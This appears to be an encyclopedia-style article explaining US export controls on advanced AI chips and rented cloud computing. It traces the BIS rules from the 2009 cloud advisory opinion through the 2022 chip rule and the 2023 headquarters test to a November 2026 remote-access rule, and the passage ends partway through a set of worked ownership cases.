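# US export controls on cloud computing and data centres by company headquarters and location

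## How US export rules classify chips, countries and companies

United States export controls on AI chips require sellers, shippers and some data-centre operators to get a government licence before advanced processors, or servers containing them, go to certain countries or companies or are put to certain uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. They also apply outside the United States, because most advanced AI chips depend on American technology at some stage of production. Since 2022 the controls have mainly targeted China, and since November 2026 they have also covered chips that a Chinese company uses remotely.

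A plan reported in March 2026 involves most of what the rules cover. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, was working with Aolani Cloud to install about 500 Nvidia Blackwell systems in Malaysia, with roughly 36,000 B200 chips in all. The hardware would probably cost more than $2.5 billion, while Aolani was then running only about $100 million worth. Engadget's *ByteDance will reportedly buy NVIDIA's latest AI chips* describes Aolani as a Singapore-based firm that would operate only in Malaysia. According to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, investors set up Aolani in late 2023 under a Cayman Islands holding company, and it had leased servers with Nvidia's older H100 chips to ByteDance since February 2025.

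The law considers where chips are located, who owns or operates them, and who uses them. In ByteDance's case, the chips are in Malaysia, the operator is a Singapore-based firm with a Cayman parent, and the user has its headquarters in China. The weight US rules give to each of these facts has varied greatly over time. In March 2026, the location and the operator mattered most. Nvidia could usually ship to Malaysia without a licence, and ByteDance was not on the US government's lists of restricted companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. Nvidia's spokesman said that the rules by design "allow clouds to be built and operated outside controlled countries". BIS has since made assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments with Chinese remote users. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU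 Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls those assertions significant but contestable.

### The regulations and their reach

BIS controls exports through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), parts 730 to 774 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The EAR cover commercial goods, software and technology, as well as "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Their main legal basis, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a proposal and take comments before a rule takes effect. BIS has therefore issued many of the chip rules as "interim final rules", which are binding at once, and takes comments afterwards.

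The EAR regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export sends an item out of the United States, as when a supplier ships servers from California to Malaysia. A reexport sends an item from one foreign country to another, such as from Taiwan to Malaysia. An in-country transfer changes an item's end user or end use within a single foreign country, even if the item doesn't move. Aolani would make such a transfer if it sold its servers to another Malaysian company or put them to a materially different use. Renting out time on a server is, on its face, none of these, since no item changes hands, and BIS left such rental largely outside the rules for years.

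For any of this to apply, an item must also be "subject to the EAR". This covers all items in the United States and US-origin items anywhere. A foreign-made product can also be covered if it contains more than a minimum share of controlled US content. The remaining route matters most for AI chips, because factories in Taiwan make nearly all of Nvidia's.

That route is the foreign direct product rule. It extends US jurisdiction to items made abroad with American technology, software or tools, or in a plant that was itself made with them. An H100 contains circuits laid out with American design software and etched with American machines, so US law can apply to one shipped from Taiwan to Johor even if it never passes through an American port. The rule has several versions, each of which defines the products it covers and the destinations, users or uses that bring those products under US law.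 BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) traces the versions for advanced computing items and supercomputers to October 2022, when they applied to goods bound for China or for certain entities there. A later rule made the advanced computing version worldwide, and Morrison Foerster note that BIS kept this scope in November 2026 when it repealed most of that later rule.

### How the rules measure a chip

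BIS sorts goods on the Commerce Control List, which BIS's *Part 738* divides into ten categories, each with the same five groups. Every entry has an export control classification number. In 3A090, the number for advanced AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. Computers and servers that contain such chips fall under 4A090. Some of these products are also on the list for another reason, such as encrypting data, and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) added ".z" paragraphs to nine other entries to cover them.

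The measure that decides whether a chip belongs in 3A090 is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

The basic step of neural-network arithmetic, multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total, counts as two operations, as it does in manufacturers' figures. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers multiplied. Most AI chips can work at several precisions, and a chip's TPP is the highest product of speed and bit length across all of them. The speed must be for "dense" arithmetic. Manufacturers often advertise a higher figure that assumes "sparsity", a technique in which the chip skips zeros, and on Nvidia's data sheets this doubles the speed.

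Nvidia's data sheet for the H100, in its SXM version for large servers, gives these values:

| Precision | Advertised speed (trillion operations per second) | Dense speed | Bit length | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 (8-bit) | 3,958, with sparsity | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 |
| FP16 (16-bit) | 1,979, with sparsity | 989.5 | 16 | 15,832 |
| FP64 (64-bit) | 67 | 67 | 64 | 4,288 |

The H100's TPP is about 15,800. The top two rows agree because the chip runs about twice as fast when the bit length is halved, so speed multiplied by bit length stays about the same. The bottom row shows why the rule takes the highest product, because at 64 bits, the precision of traditional scientific computing, the same chip would fall below the main threshold.

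A second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with modern three-dimensional transistors. It catches small, efficient chips that a buyer could wire together in large numbers. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and so a density of about 19.4. The thresholds for processors are:

- **3A090.a**, the stricter class: a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a performance density of at least 5.92.
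- **3A090.b**: a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres fall outside both classes unless their TPP is 4,800 or more. This exempts most gaming graphics cards, but not the most powerful ones. Since December 2024, a further paragraph, 3A090.c, has covered high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies data to AI processors.

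Because the thresholds are published, chip designers can design products to fall just below them. Nvidia's H20, made for the Chinese market, performed 296 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, which gave it a TPP of 2,368. Its silicon was the same size as the H100's, so its performance density was about 2.9. These figures put it just below both limbs of 3A090.b, and Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence until the US government separately required one in April 2025.

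Some factories also make chips without knowing what their customers intend to do with them. BIS (2025) revised 3A090.a and added a note to it in January 2025. Under the resulting rules, a factory must presume that certain advanced logic chips fall under 3A090.a and are meant for data centres unless one of several listed grounds overcomes the presumption.

The TPP of individual chips can be added together, so the rules can deal with whole data centres. A server with eight H100s, for example, has a TPP of about 127,000. The August 2026 text of the EAR on CustomsMobile already requires licence applicants to add up the TPP of every integrated circuit and state the total.

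### Country Groups

The EAR sort countries in two ways. The Commerce Country Chart lists each country against each reason for control, and an exporter needs no licence for a given reason if the relevant boxes are empty. The Country Groups mainly show which licence exceptions are available, and secondarily mark countries of particular concern, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Understanding the Difference Between the Various Country Lists in the EAR*. The chip controls instead name Country Groups directly in the licence requirement, so BIS now uses lists it drew up for other purposes to determine who can buy AI chips freely.

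The examples below follow BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* as it stood in August 2026, read beside the January 2024 edition.

| Group | Original purpose of the list | Examples | Part in the chip rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A:1 | Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among governments on exports of arms and dual-use goods, except Malta, Russia and Ukraine; the column descends from the West's Cold War export-control bloc | Japan, Germany, India, Mexico | Helps to identify trusted chip designers |
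| A:5 | Close partners, eligible for a broad licence exception called Strategic Trade Authorization | United Kingdom, South Korea, India; the United Arab Emirates since July 2026 | Generally outside the chip licence requirement, with special terms for the Emirates |
| A:6 | Partners eligible for a narrower form of the same exception | Israel, Singapore, Taiwan | Outside the general requirement even if also in group D |
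| D:1 | National security concerns; many members are communist or formerly Soviet states | China, Russia, Vietnam, Kazakhstan | Licence required |
| D:4 | Concerns about missile technology | Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Pakistan, Israel | Licence required, except where A:5 or A:6 also applies |
| D:5 | Countries under a US arms embargo | China, Russia, Iran, Haiti | Licence required; also the basis of the headquarters test |

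Columns A:5 and A:6 appear in the 2014 edition of the table but not in the 2012 edition. BIS copies D:5 from the State Department's list of embargoed countries, and the State Department's version prevails if the two differ.

The chip rules borrow older country lists, with some odd results. Exports of AI chips to Saudi Arabia and Qatar need a licence because both countries are on a list about missiles. Malaysia and Indonesia are in neither group A nor group D, so the general requirement did not cover them, although American officials suspected that smugglers were moving chips through Malaysia. Singapore, which raised similar worries, is on a list of partners. A rule that uses group D:5 to cover Chinese companies also covers companies from Haiti and the Central African Republic.

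Group membership also changes, so a shipment's status depends on its date. Since January 2024, Cyprus has left group D and Nicaragua has joined it. The United Arab Emirates moved from D:3 and D:4 to A:5, the group of close partners, on 10 July 2026. However, the Federal Register notice *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) kept the licence requirement for AI chips going there unless the recipient and all end users are Emirati government agencies or approved companies. A:5 membership therefore eases chip exports to the Emirates much less than to Germany.

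The rules name Macau separately because it is in D:1, D:3 and D:4 but not in D:5. Macau and Hong Kong are both special administrative regions of China, but the EAR treat Macau as a separate destination and have counted Hong Kong as part of China since 2020. A rule that named only D:5 would therefore cover a company based in Beijing or Hong Kong but not one based in Macau. BIS extended its chip controls from China to Macau in January 2023, citing the risk that goods would be sent on to the mainland. In October 2023 it widened them to the countries in D:1, D:4 and D:5, and since then the rules have used phrases such as "Country Group D:5 or Macau".

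### Destinations, end users and end uses

A destination control depends on the country an item is sent to. For example, an exporter needs a licence to send an H100 to Vietnam, whether the recipient is a university in Hanoi or a state company. The exporter can check the destination against a list.

End-user controls apply to particular parties. The best known is the Entity List, which names organisations that the US government has reasonable cause to believe are acting, or may act, against American security or foreign policy interests. BIS's *Addition of Entities to and Revision of Entry on the Entity List* (2024) is a typical set of additions. Blacklisting a company can have quick effects even when its country is in good standing. In November 2026 the United States blacklisted Speedmatrix, the Malaysian unit of the Singapore company Megaspeed. The New York Times had reported that Speedmatrix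 ran Nvidia chips in Johor for the Chinese company Alibaba (Tan, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, 2026). The data-centre company DayOne then cut ties with Speedmatrix, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026).

End-use controls depend on what someone will do with the item. An older one restricts goods for missiles with a range of 300 kilometres or more in D:4 countries. In October 2022, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* added one for certain items intended for a supercomputer in China. These controls can cover goods that need no licence in ordinary trade. They are harder to comply with because the exporter has to find out about a future use that only the customer may know.

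The headquarters test, which dates from October 2023, picks out companies by the country where they or their ultimate parents are headquartered, not by where the chips go, so it does not fit neatly into any of these descriptions.

The controls also apply cumulatively, so a shipment that meets the destination rules can still fail the end-user or end-use checks. Even the UAE companies that BIS approved by name in July 2026 remain subject to those checks.

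End-use controls generally bind a party only if it has "knowledge", which the EAR define to include both certainty and awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. The government may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of them. A server vendor therefore does not protect itself by declining to ask who will rent the machines. BIS publishes a list of "red flags", circumstances suggesting that an item is headed for a wrong user, use or place, and its December 2024 rule added eight. Whether a probability is "high" is a judgement, and a seller two or three contracts away from the final user may have little evidence on which to base it.

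### Exceptions and licence reviews

An exporter can sometimes ship without applying for a required licence by using a licence exception, a standing permission in the regulations for transactions that meet set conditions. One example is Strategic Trade Authorization, the exception behind groups A:5 and A:6. Two others cover AI chips that are less powerful or not meant for data centres. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) separated these two partly by geography. Under Notified Advanced Computing, an exporter must notify BIS before sending eligible chips to Macau, to a D:5 country or to a company headquartered in one. Eligible shipments to other D:1 and D:4 destinations fall under the other exception and need no notice. Data-centre chips in 3A090.a, such as the H100, qualify for neither exception.

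If no exception fits, the exporter applies to BIS for a licence, and the chance of getting one depends heavily on the rule's review policy. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse by default, and the applicant has to give them a reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, officials have no default answer and weigh the chip, the customer, the use and the safeguards.

In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, with conditions. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker ships to customers for use in the United States, and the recipient must screen its customers so that prohibited parties cannot use the chips remotely. Nvidia's H200 became eligible for case-by-case review, but its Blackwell chips, including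 the B200, stayed barred. For part of 2026, a Chinese company could rent thousands of B200s in Malaysia but could not buy one for a data centre in China.

### The rules in December 2026

The rules still require a licence to send advanced computing items to countries in D:1, D:4 or D:5, with the exceptions described above, and to supply them to companies headquartered in D:5 or Macau, wherever those companies operate. On 19 November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added two more licence requirements. One is for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies. The other applies, wherever the data centre is, to chips that will give companies headquartered in D:5 or Macau remote use of more than 12 million TPP. New chips for a cluster like Aolani's would now need a licence under both new requirements.

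## 2009 to 2022: chips controlled by destination, rented computing left outside

Before November 2026, a data-centre operator outside China could generally rent controlled AI chips to a Chinese company without a licence from BIS. This position dates from a BIS letter of January 2009. BIS gave consistent answers in 2011 and 2014, and when it restricted AI chips for China in October 2022, it regulated shipments and left those answers in place. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes the remote access rule as materially narrowing the old position without completely reversing it.

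### The 2009 opinion

BIS answers some questions from companies in "advisory opinions", letters that apply the EAR to the facts a company describes. In October 2008 a company asked about customers who stored data or ran programs on a provider's computers over the internet. It told BIS that the software that customers had to download was generally open source, and that the provider could not see what customers were running.

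BIS (2009) reasoned that the EAR regulate the movement of commodities, software and technology, and that a provider of computing capacity sends none of these to the customer. The customer sends data to the machine and receives results, but the processor does not move. The provider therefore exports nothing, and its service is not subject to the EAR.

The remaining question was who exported the results, since data leaving an American server might itself be controlled technology. The EAR define an exporter as a person in the United States who has the authority to control the sending of an item and acts as a party that gets the main benefit of the transaction. BIS decided that the user got the benefit of exporting the results. A foreign user could not be the exporter because it was not in the United States, and the provider was not the exporter either unless it acted as the user's agent. Responsibility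 is easier to assign when the user is American. Nixon Peabody's *The Export Control Implications of Cloud Computing* (2011) gives the example of an American company that uploads controlled technical data to a cloud, from which someone in India downloads it. The government would probably hold the American company responsible.

Several things remained controlled:

- Software that the provider sent to the customer, unless it was publicly available.
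- Non-public technology, such as manuals or technical assistance showing the customer how to use the system.
- Any service that an American person or company knew would directly help to develop, make or use missiles in or by a D:4 country, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere.
- Services to sanctioned countries and persons, which might need a separate licence from the Treasury Department.

The weapons restriction applied to services even when no item moved, but only if the provider had "knowledge" as the EAR defines it. BIS also told the company that it need not ask about customers' nationality. If the company knew a customer was doing missile work, it had to consider where the customer was. A citizen of a D:4 country working elsewhere did not trigger the restriction by nationality alone.

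The EAR already limited remote use in one place, a licence exception for computers known as APP. It let exporters ship certain machines without a licence on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, in person or "computationally". The company argued that this was unworkable in a cloud, where software sends each job to whatever machine is free. BIS agreed to drop the condition where customers could reach several systems at once and nobody could tell which one they were using. This reasoning applies much less well to a cluster reserved for one customer.

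### The opinions of 2011 and 2014

Under the EAR, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States can count as a "deemed export". Cloud providers employed foreign network administrators who might see such technology in customers' files. BIS addressed this in "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports", listed in its *Advisory Opinions* under 11 January 2011. It reasoned that the provider was not an exporter, and so did not make a deemed export when a foreign administrator monitored or screened customers' data.

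Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) objected that the deemed export concept exists precisely to cover people who give access without exporting anything. This seems right, and the opinion also left a practical problem. Braverman and Wong's *Cloud Computing* (2013) pointed out that if neither the provider nor its administrator was responsible, only the customer could be. Yet customers usually did not know where the servers were or who had access to them.

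BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concerned software that customers used online without downloading it. BIS applied its 2009 reasoning and found no export of software, although technology might still be exported. The company had asked about encryption programs that some foreign governments could not freely obtain, and BIS replied that those governments could use the programs on an American server without a licence. For servers abroad, a company could export such a program to a non-government operator in most countries under a licence exception, and if government users then ran it remotely, this was not a reexport to them. Chinese companies later used chips abroad in a similar way, with a permitted shipment to an operator followed by remote use that the EAR did not count as a transfer.

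Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* observed that a remote user gets the same use of a program as someone who has installed it. The objection applies even more strongly to chips, because a company training an AI model needs the chips' calculations and has little reason to care who holds the hardware. Still, the opinions were clear and convenient for providers. DeButts (2014) wrote that the third opinion completed the explanation of how providers could serve customers abroad without export authorisation.

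### The October 2022 rule

BIS issued its first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022, and the chip provisions took effect two weeks later. The original version of 3A090 had two conditions, and a chip had to meet both:

- Its TPP was at least 4,800, equal for example to 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second.
- It could exchange data with other chips, not counting ordinary working memory, at 600 gigabytes per second or more in total.

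The condition on data exchange targeted chips suited to working in large groups, which is how developers train big AI models. Chips with the same arithmetic speed but slower connections were therefore not covered. Nvidia's A100 was the best-known chip that met both conditions.

Anyone exporting, reexporting or transferring such a chip, or a computer containing one, "to or within" China now needed a licence, and BIS would review applications with a presumption of denial. The few licence exceptions covered shipments for the US government and repairs or software updates for equipment already lawfully in China. BIS expected these requirements to produce about 1,600 extra licence applications a year.

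The foreign direct product rule for these chips still covered only goods bound for China, so it did not apply to a chip shipped from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Singapore.

A company's headquarters mattered in parts of the rule, but mostly as a reason for leniency. BIS reviewed licence applications for manufacturing equipment case by case if the equipment was for a chip factory in China whose owner was headquartered in the United States or a partner country. A temporary licence, valid until April 2023, let many foreign companies keep assembling and testing covered chips in China for customers elsewhere. Data centres got no such relief, so an American cloud company could not freely bring new A100s into its Chinese facility. BIS used headquarters to restrict Chinese companies' exports of certain chip-production technology from China, but not to restrict their purchases of chips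 for use abroad.

Alongside the chip control, the supercomputer control required a licence for specified items, including some that were not AI chips, when a party knew they would go into a supercomputer in China or be used to build, run or repair one. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second. On Nvidia's figures, about 1,500 H100s would reach the 64-bit threshold. BIS allowed no licence exceptions and again presumed denial. Although this was an end-use control, it too depended on location, because the supercomputer had to be in China or on its way there.

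In a third part of the rule, BIS extended US jurisdiction over foreign-made goods for 28 Chinese entities already on the Entity List, including the speech-recognition company iFlytek, the facial-recognition company SenseTime and seven national supercomputing centres. Suppliers needed a licence for the covered goods if one of these entities was a party to the transaction, even when the goods were not going to China. BIS explained that many supercomputer parts were made outside the United States, so ordinary export controls would have had little effect.

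### BIS's reasons

BIS gave military modernisation as its main reason. It said China was using advanced computing to make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate, and to improve autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming. BIS was also concerned about weapons design, because supercomputers can simulate nuclear explosions, hypersonic flight and the effects of weapons on a battlefield, and about surveillance, because the Chinese authorities used AI tools to monitor and track citizens without regard for human rights.

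The rule's most specific evidence is about particular institutions. In 2015, the US government put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List for using American processors in the Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 supercomputers, which it believed were used for work on nuclear explosives. BIS listed five more of the 28 entities in 2019 and seven in 2021 over links to the military or to weapons programmes.

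This evidence would support controls on those entities, but not, by itself, a licence requirement for every company in China. To justify the broader requirement, BIS cited "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of removing barriers between civilian research and the defence industry. If a civilian laboratory may pass its results to the army, an exporter cannot rely on the laboratory's description of its work. The argument is plausible, but BIS did not estimate in the rule how often such sharing happens or how much of China's computing served military purposes.

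None of these reasons depends on where the chips are. A weapons simulation or surveillance model is just as useful to its owner if a computer in Singapore produced it, provided the owner is willing to send the data there. BIS wrote that it wanted to restrict China's "access to advanced computing", but the rule restricted the delivery of hardware to China.

### The subsidiary gap and the rental gap

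At the end of 2022, a supplier would have needed a licence to ship 1,000 A100s to an AI company in Hangzhou, even if the company was not on the Entity List. The supplier would almost certainly not have got the licence.

The company could instead have a subsidiary in Singapore buy the chips and install them there. The October rule required a licence for chips going to China, not Singapore, and the subsidiary's Chinese ownership made no difference. Engineers in Hangzhou could then log in and use the chips. The company could also build in the United States. *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*, published in May 2023 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that an Alibaba data centre in Virginia or a Tencent one in San Francisco could buy controlled chips, because the chips would not be sent to China.

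The company could also rent computing power without using a subsidiary. An unrelated operator in Singapore could lawfully buy A100s and sell time on them to the company in Hangzhou. Under the 2009 opinion this was a service, so the rental required no export licence, and the operator did not have to ask who owned its customer.

When a foreign subsidiary bought chips, there was a shipment to a Chinese-owned company, and BIS could require a licence based on the buyer's ownership. It did so in October 2023, with what the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes as a worldwide requirement for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. When chips were rented, the only shipment went to the operator, perhaps long before the Chinese customer appeared. BIS left that gap open until November 2026, when it began to require licences for chips meant to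 supply large amounts of computing power to such companies. For the three years in between, the Hangzhou company could still rent A100s from the operator in Singapore, although its subsidiary there could not freely buy them.

### Whether to control rented computing

At first, the case for leaving cloud services alone was commercial. In a July 2011 report for the Brookings Institution, Villasenor described an inherent tension between cloud computing, which frees users from tracking where data goes, and export rules, which depend on where it goes. He wanted BIS to adapt the rules to protect national security while still letting American companies benefit from the cloud.

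After October 2022, debate turned to whether a control could work. CSET advised against controlling cloud access for all users in China because it seemed infeasible and might do harm. It read the EAR's controls on items, end uses and end users as unable to cover services, so BIS would have to restrict what "US persons" did. That term covers American citizens anywhere and companies in the United States, but not the separately incorporated foreign subsidiaries of American firms. No other country had an equivalent rule, so foreign cloud companies could avoid the control by keeping Americans off their China sales teams, and most of the burden would fall on American companies. Providers also had no duty to record where their customers were or which chips those customers used. Chinese customers could also rent larger numbers of weaker, uncontrolled chips.

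These were serious objections to a rule on the sale of cloud services. They are weaker objections to BIS's eventual approach of controlling the supply of chips to a data centre according to who would use the chips.

*Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, treated doing nothing as a reasonable short-term option because advanced chips had probably reached China before the rule. However, a Financial Times report that iFlytek was renting A100s it could not buy had made the gap hard to ignore, though CSET cautioned that the report did not show that the provider was outside China. CSIS considered requiring licences for all cloud customers, for Chinese customers only, or for particular uses such as facial recognition. It judged a control on selected end users most practical because BIS already had a system for it, but conceded that listed companies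 could keep changing their names. A control based on use would be narrower but would depend on customers being honest about their plans.

Egan and Heim (2023) were more critical, warning that unrestricted digital access offered hostile militaries a way around the chip controls. By October 2023 BIS had voiced a similar concern and asked for comments. In its *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule*, CSET again opposed restrictions on American providers, partly because BIS had already dealt with what CSET considered the greatest threat, Chinese cloud companies' own data centres abroad. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, argued that renting could give the government more flexible and precise control than selling chips. A seller has little power over a chip after delivery, while a cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time,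 provided it knows who the customer is.

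## October 2023: the headquarters and ultimate-parent test

BIS addressed the subsidiary gap in a rule published on 25 October 2023, which took effect on 17 November. From then on, a supplier needed a licence to sell A100s to the Hangzhou company's subsidiary in Singapore, because the subsidiary's ultimate parent was headquartered in China. The rule also extended the ordinary licence requirement from China and Macau to several dozen other countries, whoever the buyer was.

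### The two licence requirements

The longer country list is a destination control. BIS required a licence to send advanced computing items to any destination in D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless the destination was also in A:5 or A:6. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), the trade body for American chip companies, counted 45 countries on the list. They included Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which was then in D:4.

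The headquarters test covers the rest of the world. BIS put it among the end-use controls, in section 744.23 of the EAR. An exporter needed a licence if all of these were true:

1. The item was an advanced computing item.
2. It was going to, or changing hands within, a country outside the destination control, such as Malaysia, Singapore or Germany.
3. It was destined for an entity "headquartered in, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in" a D:5 country or Macau.
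4. The exporter had "knowledge" of this at the time of the transaction.

BIS stated that the test also applied in A:5 and A:6 countries, so it covered a Chinese group's subsidiary in London or Tokyo. Because the third condition uses "or", a subsidiary with its own head office in Kuala Lumpur still meets it if the group that owns it has its headquarters in Beijing.

BIS also widened the foreign direct product rule so that US law would cover foreign-made chips going anywhere in the world "to or for" one of these companies. In a note, it explained that the company could be any party to the transaction, including the purchaser, an intermediate recipient or the end user. A chip that a Chinese group buys in Taiwan is therefore subject to the EAR even if an unrelated firm takes delivery in Singapore.

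The United States is the only place the test does not reach. BIS explained in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023) that a shipment into the country is neither an export nor a reexport. The rule therefore did not affect Chinese cloud companies' data centres in Virginia and California, which CSET had pointed out in May 2023.

The chance of getting a licence depended on both the location and the buyer. The first two columns below show the policy for the D-group countries, as described in the law firm Fenwick's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules*.

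| Buyer of an H100 | For use in China | For use in Vietnam | For use in Malaysia or Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| No headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau | Licence, presumption of denial | Licence, presumption of approval | No licence under either requirement |
| Headquarters or ultimate parent in China | Licence, presumption of denial | Licence, presumption of denial | Licence, no presumption of approval |

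The rules were looser for weaker chips, which a Chinese group's subsidiary in Malaysia could receive under Notified Advanced Computing. After the exporter gave notice, BIS had 25 days to decide whether to require a licence application, and it said it would consider the quantity and the end user as well as the chip. The Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to drop the notice requirement for chips staying outside D:5 and Macau.

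A company's headquarters also determined whether it could use a new temporary licence for assembling, testing and distributing chips in the D-group countries, valid until the end of 2025. A German company's plant in Vietnam could use the licence for chips whose final users were outside those countries, but not if the final user was a company headquartered in China, even one operating in Europe.

### BIS's reasons

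BIS added countries to the list to make it harder for chips to reach China through third countries, particularly those with commercial and research ties to China in AI. It noted that the added countries were already in group D, but the concerns that had put them there were not evidence that anyone was smuggling chips through them. BIS did not name a country through which chips had been diverted or estimate how many had been.

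The presumption of approval helps explain this choice. If BIS expected to approve most sales to Vietnam or Saudi Arabia, the licence requirement mainly let officials see who was buying before the chips left and refuse suspicious orders.

BIS justified the headquarters test by citing "credible open source reporting" that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and were using and running data centres outside China. It feared these companies would set up cloud servers abroad and continue to train AI models there. It named Chinese-headquartered cloud providers outside China as an example of the companies it was targeting.

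The headquarters test follows from the reasons BIS gave in 2022, which did not depend on where the chips were. The same reasons would also support controlling rented chips, and the reports BIS cited covered both Chinese companies' purchases and their access to foreign data centres. However, BIS only asked for comments on renting.

BIS forecast about 200 extra licence applications a year and 3,000 notices for weaker chips. It said the 2022 rule had produced fewer applications in its first year than it had predicted.

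### Establishing where a company is headquartered

BIS did not define "headquartered" or "ultimate parent" in 2023, but it asked the public for comments on their definition, including whether exporters could get the information they needed. On 29 December 2023, six weeks after the test took effect, BIS published answers on matters such as how to measure a chip's area, but they defined neither term.

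The Semiconductor Industry Association thought the test could be read either as a simple, objective one, such as place of incorporation, or as a broader assessment of a company's connections to a country. It wanted the first reading, so that the test would cover only companies organised under the law of Macau or a D:5 country.

That definition would be easy to apply but would defeat much of the rule's purpose. Alibaba and Tencent are run from Hangzhou and Shenzhen, but their listed parent companies are incorporated in the Cayman Islands. Under the association's definition, their data centres abroad could have kept buying H100s. The ordinary meaning of headquarters, the place from which senior managers run a company, fits BIS's stated aim much better. But this location is harder to prove, because a company can hold board meetings in one country while its chief executive works in another.

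To identify the "ultimate parent", the exporter has to follow the ownership chain up to a company that no other company controls. This is simple when every subsidiary in the chain is wholly owned, but much harder when several shareholders own parts of a company, because BIS did not say what share or powers make an owner a parent. The association asked BIS for specific criteria for "control" if it meant to rely on that idea.

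It also asked whether exporters must get a certificate from every customer and whether they can rely on a customer's website. It asked whether they must check again later, since headquarters can move without notice, and whether BIS would take the difficulty into account when an exporter made a mistake. BIS provided a model certificate in the October rule, but it concerns whether a product is subject to the EAR, not who owns the customer.

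The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) advises exporters to trace a customer's ultimate beneficial owners, meaning the people who finally own or control it. This is sensible, although it answers a slightly different question, since the rule asks about the top company and not the people behind it. A careful exporter would probably want:

- Company register extracts for the customer and each company above it.
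- A group chart up to the top company, showing voting rights as well as shares.
- Recent audited accounts. Under international accounting standards, a company has to name its parent and its ultimate controlling party.
- Evidence of where senior managers work and where the board meets.
- A signed statement of the headquarters and ultimate parent, with a promise to report changes.

The signed statement is weak evidence on its own, because a dishonest customer can sign a false one. Shareholder agreements also matter if the customer has more than one large owner.

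BIS added five red flags in October 2023, mostly about chip factories and supercomputers. One concerned a factory asked to make a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory for a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. In another, BIS told exporters to look at what a customer had advertised before 7 October 2022. Exporters can check headquarters in the same way. If an archived website lists a head office in Shenzhen and the current one lists an address in Singapore, the exporter should ask what the company actually moved.

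Other signs are a matter of common sense. A seller should be wary if the customer is a few months old and is ordering hundreds of servers, if a Chinese company is paying, if engineers in China are settling the technical specification, or if a holding company's only directors work for a firm that supplies directors. None of this proves that the customer has a Chinese parent, but a seller who ignored several such signs would find it hard to deny that it had "knowledge".

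### Four ownership cases

The cases below apply the 2023 wording to a sale of H100 servers, and assume that no party is on a restricted list.

The exporter clearly needs a licence when the buyer is a Malaysian company wholly owned by a Chinese group. BIS wrote the test for this case. Malaysia was outside the destination control in 2023, but the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country. The licence is required even if the company has Malaysian managers or serves only Malaysian customers.

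Whether a licence is required is less clear if the Malaysian subsidiary is only a distributor and the servers are for an unrelated Malaysian hospital. The subsidiary is a party to the transaction, which is enough to bring chips made in Taiwan under the EAR. But the licence requirement depends on whether the item is "destined for" a company covered by the test. The Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS about chips that pass through a Chinese company to an end user with no connection to D:5. Until BIS answers, an exporter would be wise to apply for a licence or use another distributor.

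The second customer is a Singapore company whose founders are Chinese nationals. Their nationality does not count under the test. If the founders live in Singapore, run the company there and own the shares personally, the company is headquartered in Singapore and has no parent company, so the sale needs no licence on this ground.

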